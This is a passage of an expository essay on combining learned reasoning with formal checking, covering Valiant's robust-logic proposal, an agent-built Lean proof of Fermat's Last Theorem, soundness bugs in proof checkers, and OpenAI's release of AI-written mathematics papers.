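Suppose a new text contains the insult and the liking but no revenge. The model should predict Revenges-1 beside Sue if Sue has Likes-1, another word has both Likes-2 and Insulted-2, and a third word has Insulted-1. These four conditions form a conjunction. The other two people can appear in many positions, so the full rule joins many such conjunctions with "or", one for each arrangement. This is a k-DNF formula, an "or" of conjunctions with at most k literals each, and here k is 4. The striking-out method, applied to conjunctions, can learn such formulas in polynomial time for any fixed k.

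In Proposition 1, Valiant generalises the example to what he calls core robust logic rules, whose left-hand side joins conditions like this one with "or". According to the proposition, some k-DNF formula over the recoded text correctly predicts the right-hand side of such a rule in every scene where no relation occurs more than once. Here k is the largest total number of places in the relations of any single condition. In the example, "insulted" and "likes" have two places each, so k is 4.

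That last restriction matters because the tokens don't record who likes whom. If the text adds that Joan likes Bill, Joan has Likes-1 too, and the formula predicts that she too will take revenge on behalf of Bob's victim. Valiant replies that the model will instead learn whatever function does well in tests on real text, where a function with this fault would do badly. As a last resort, the system could make no predictions about relations wherever one is repeated. The reply is reasonable for an engineer, but ordinary text repeats relations all the time, so trust in the system there rests on test results rather than on the proposition.

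Learnability in polynomial time also doesn't guarantee that learning is practical. Suppose a text has 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the recoding doubles the vocabulary and adds nine tokens to each word. Valiant's encoding turns this text into a string of 950 million yes/no features. These can form about 10^34 conjunctions of four features, too many for any computer to eliminate one by one. Valiant instead relies on neural networks as a heuristic, and hopes that the short distances between related words make the task much easier than the worst case.

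The recoding is more compact than Valiant's original method for robust logic, which needed a separate feature for every pair of objects and every relation, or a million features per relation for a text of 1,000 words. The recoding makes the text at most about ten times as long, if he gets the block size he is aiming for. A language model starts a fresh computation for every token it writes, and Valiant points out that whatever it has worked out internally about who did what is lost unless it appears in the text. The model can also output the added tokens, which would preserve these relations for the next step. He regards chain of thought as a less principled form of this idea.

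Valiant says that the proposal "needs experimentation and empirical validation". Open questions include how accurate the analysing program must be and whether a network can learn to apply several rules in a row within one computation.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In mathematics, a reasoner that makes mistakes can still produce exact results if a computer checks its proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough to make every step checkable. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from theorems already proved.

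In August 2026 Anthropic used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's language model Claude took 11 days to translate a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, into Lean, along with all the mathematics it depends on. They wrote 13 million lines, building on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics, and on earlier work by mathematicians. People occasionally set priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

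The agents made mistakes, as a companion report, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, shows. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, an agent discovered that it had approved a different false statement because it had cancelled an operation that can't be cancelled, which is roughly like concluding from a² = b² that a = b.

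Mistakes of this kind would ruin a long, unchecked chain of reasoning. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, adding up those chances would give no guarantee that the whole proof was correct. Even a 90% guarantee would require each theorem's chance of error to be at most about 1 in 295,000. Because the kernel checks every step, the proof's length doesn't make it less reliable. A false lemma wastes the agents' time, because they will never find a proof of it that a sound checker accepts, but it can't enter the result.

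A learned prover can then succeed even if most of its attempts fail. If each attempt at a lemma independently has a 10% chance of producing a valid proof, the prover has a 99% chance of finding one within 44 attempts. Learning affects which proofs the system finds and how quickly, and the deductive checker ensures that the proofs the system keeps are valid.

György and colleagues had anticipated this, writing that when a learned component only guides a search through formal steps, its failures may slow the system down but can't make its answers wrong. The Fermat proof is strong evidence that this arrangement works on a scale few people would have expected in 2025. It counts against the claim that a learning system must become exact before it can produce reliable deductions, though it also confirms that the learned part alone was not exact.

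The Fermat project gives mixed support to Belle and Marcus (2026), who argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that the best route to reliable AI is to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. One of their examples is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model works with a separate deduction engine to find proofs of geometry theorems. The project's use of Claude with Lean is also such a combination. But Belle and Marcus hold that neural networks are good at recognising patterns and struggle with reasoning that has many parts, citing studies from 2018 and 2022 among others. In the project, a general-purpose language model planned the argument and wrote the proofs, which is hard to describe as pattern recognition rather than reasoning.

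The project is relevant to Valiant's point about losing information between computations, though it provides no direct evidence about his recoding. In Anthropic's first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept an explicit graph of which theorems depended on which. Unlike Valiant's rules, which are only approximately true, each entry in this graph was an exact statement with a checked proof.

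### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's theorem about all natural numbers a, b and c. It looks right and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, a theorem about every whole number strictly between 2 and 3 is true because there are no such numbers.

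For Fermat's theorem, the check is simple. The statement is one line long, and a program confirmed that it matches the one in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. By the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof in October 2026. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the statement, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully.

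According to Xena, the existence of the proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would probably be false and therefore unprovable. A definition that is too broad could still go unnoticed, because a longer list is easier to prove complete. The checker guarantees the deduction, but people's confidence that the deduction proves the right theorem is partly inductive. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, also warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

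The checker can also have bugs. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe one in the kernel, fixed on 28 July, that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that the bug was discovered through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

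In September the security firm Trail of Bits found a fault outside Lean's kernel. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that two ways of evaluating the same text operation gave different results. Lean could therefore derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and use that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Listing the assumptions behind the "proof" reveals the trick, because they include the assumption that Lean's compiler can be trusted.

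Anthropic's team required its proof to use only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof would have failed the team's checks if it had relied on any such assumption. The team also ran the whole proof through nanoda, an independently written version of the kernel. A second checker adds assurance but not certainty. The discoverer of the July bug showed that a single file could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. This is a serious concern if someone is trying to deceive the checkers, but much less of one for accidental errors.

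### Proofs that nobody has checked by machine

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows what a learned reasoner can do with and without a checker. It contained 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, with results on 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven.

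A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on its construction. This is the kind of failure that worries György and colleagues, since one wrong step undid three results.

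About 45% of the papers did. Xena notes that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In such cases, the checker supports part of the paper, and the rest depends on the model's reasoning and human readers.

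That leaves about 400 papers without a formal proof, of which OpenAI had withdrawn three by mid-November. If the rest are correct, the model's error rate on the papers it selected to write is below 1%. That would be remarkably low for research mathematics and would favour the view that ordinary training is enough for most purposes. But readers may find more errors, and they can't tell from a low average which papers contain them.

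Outside mathematics, it is often harder to use a checker. György and colleagues mention calculating an insurance payout from the rules of a policy. A program could verify that the payout follows, but only after someone had translated the policy and the customer's letter into formal language. They cite a 2025 system that correctly translated 76% of problems that resembled its training data and 46% of those that didn't. Those figures will have improved, but a mistranslated letter still leads to a wrong payout, even if the deduction is careful. And for a question such as whether Sue will take revenge on Bob, nobody can write down exact rules for a program to check, so the reasoner has to rely on rules that are usually right.
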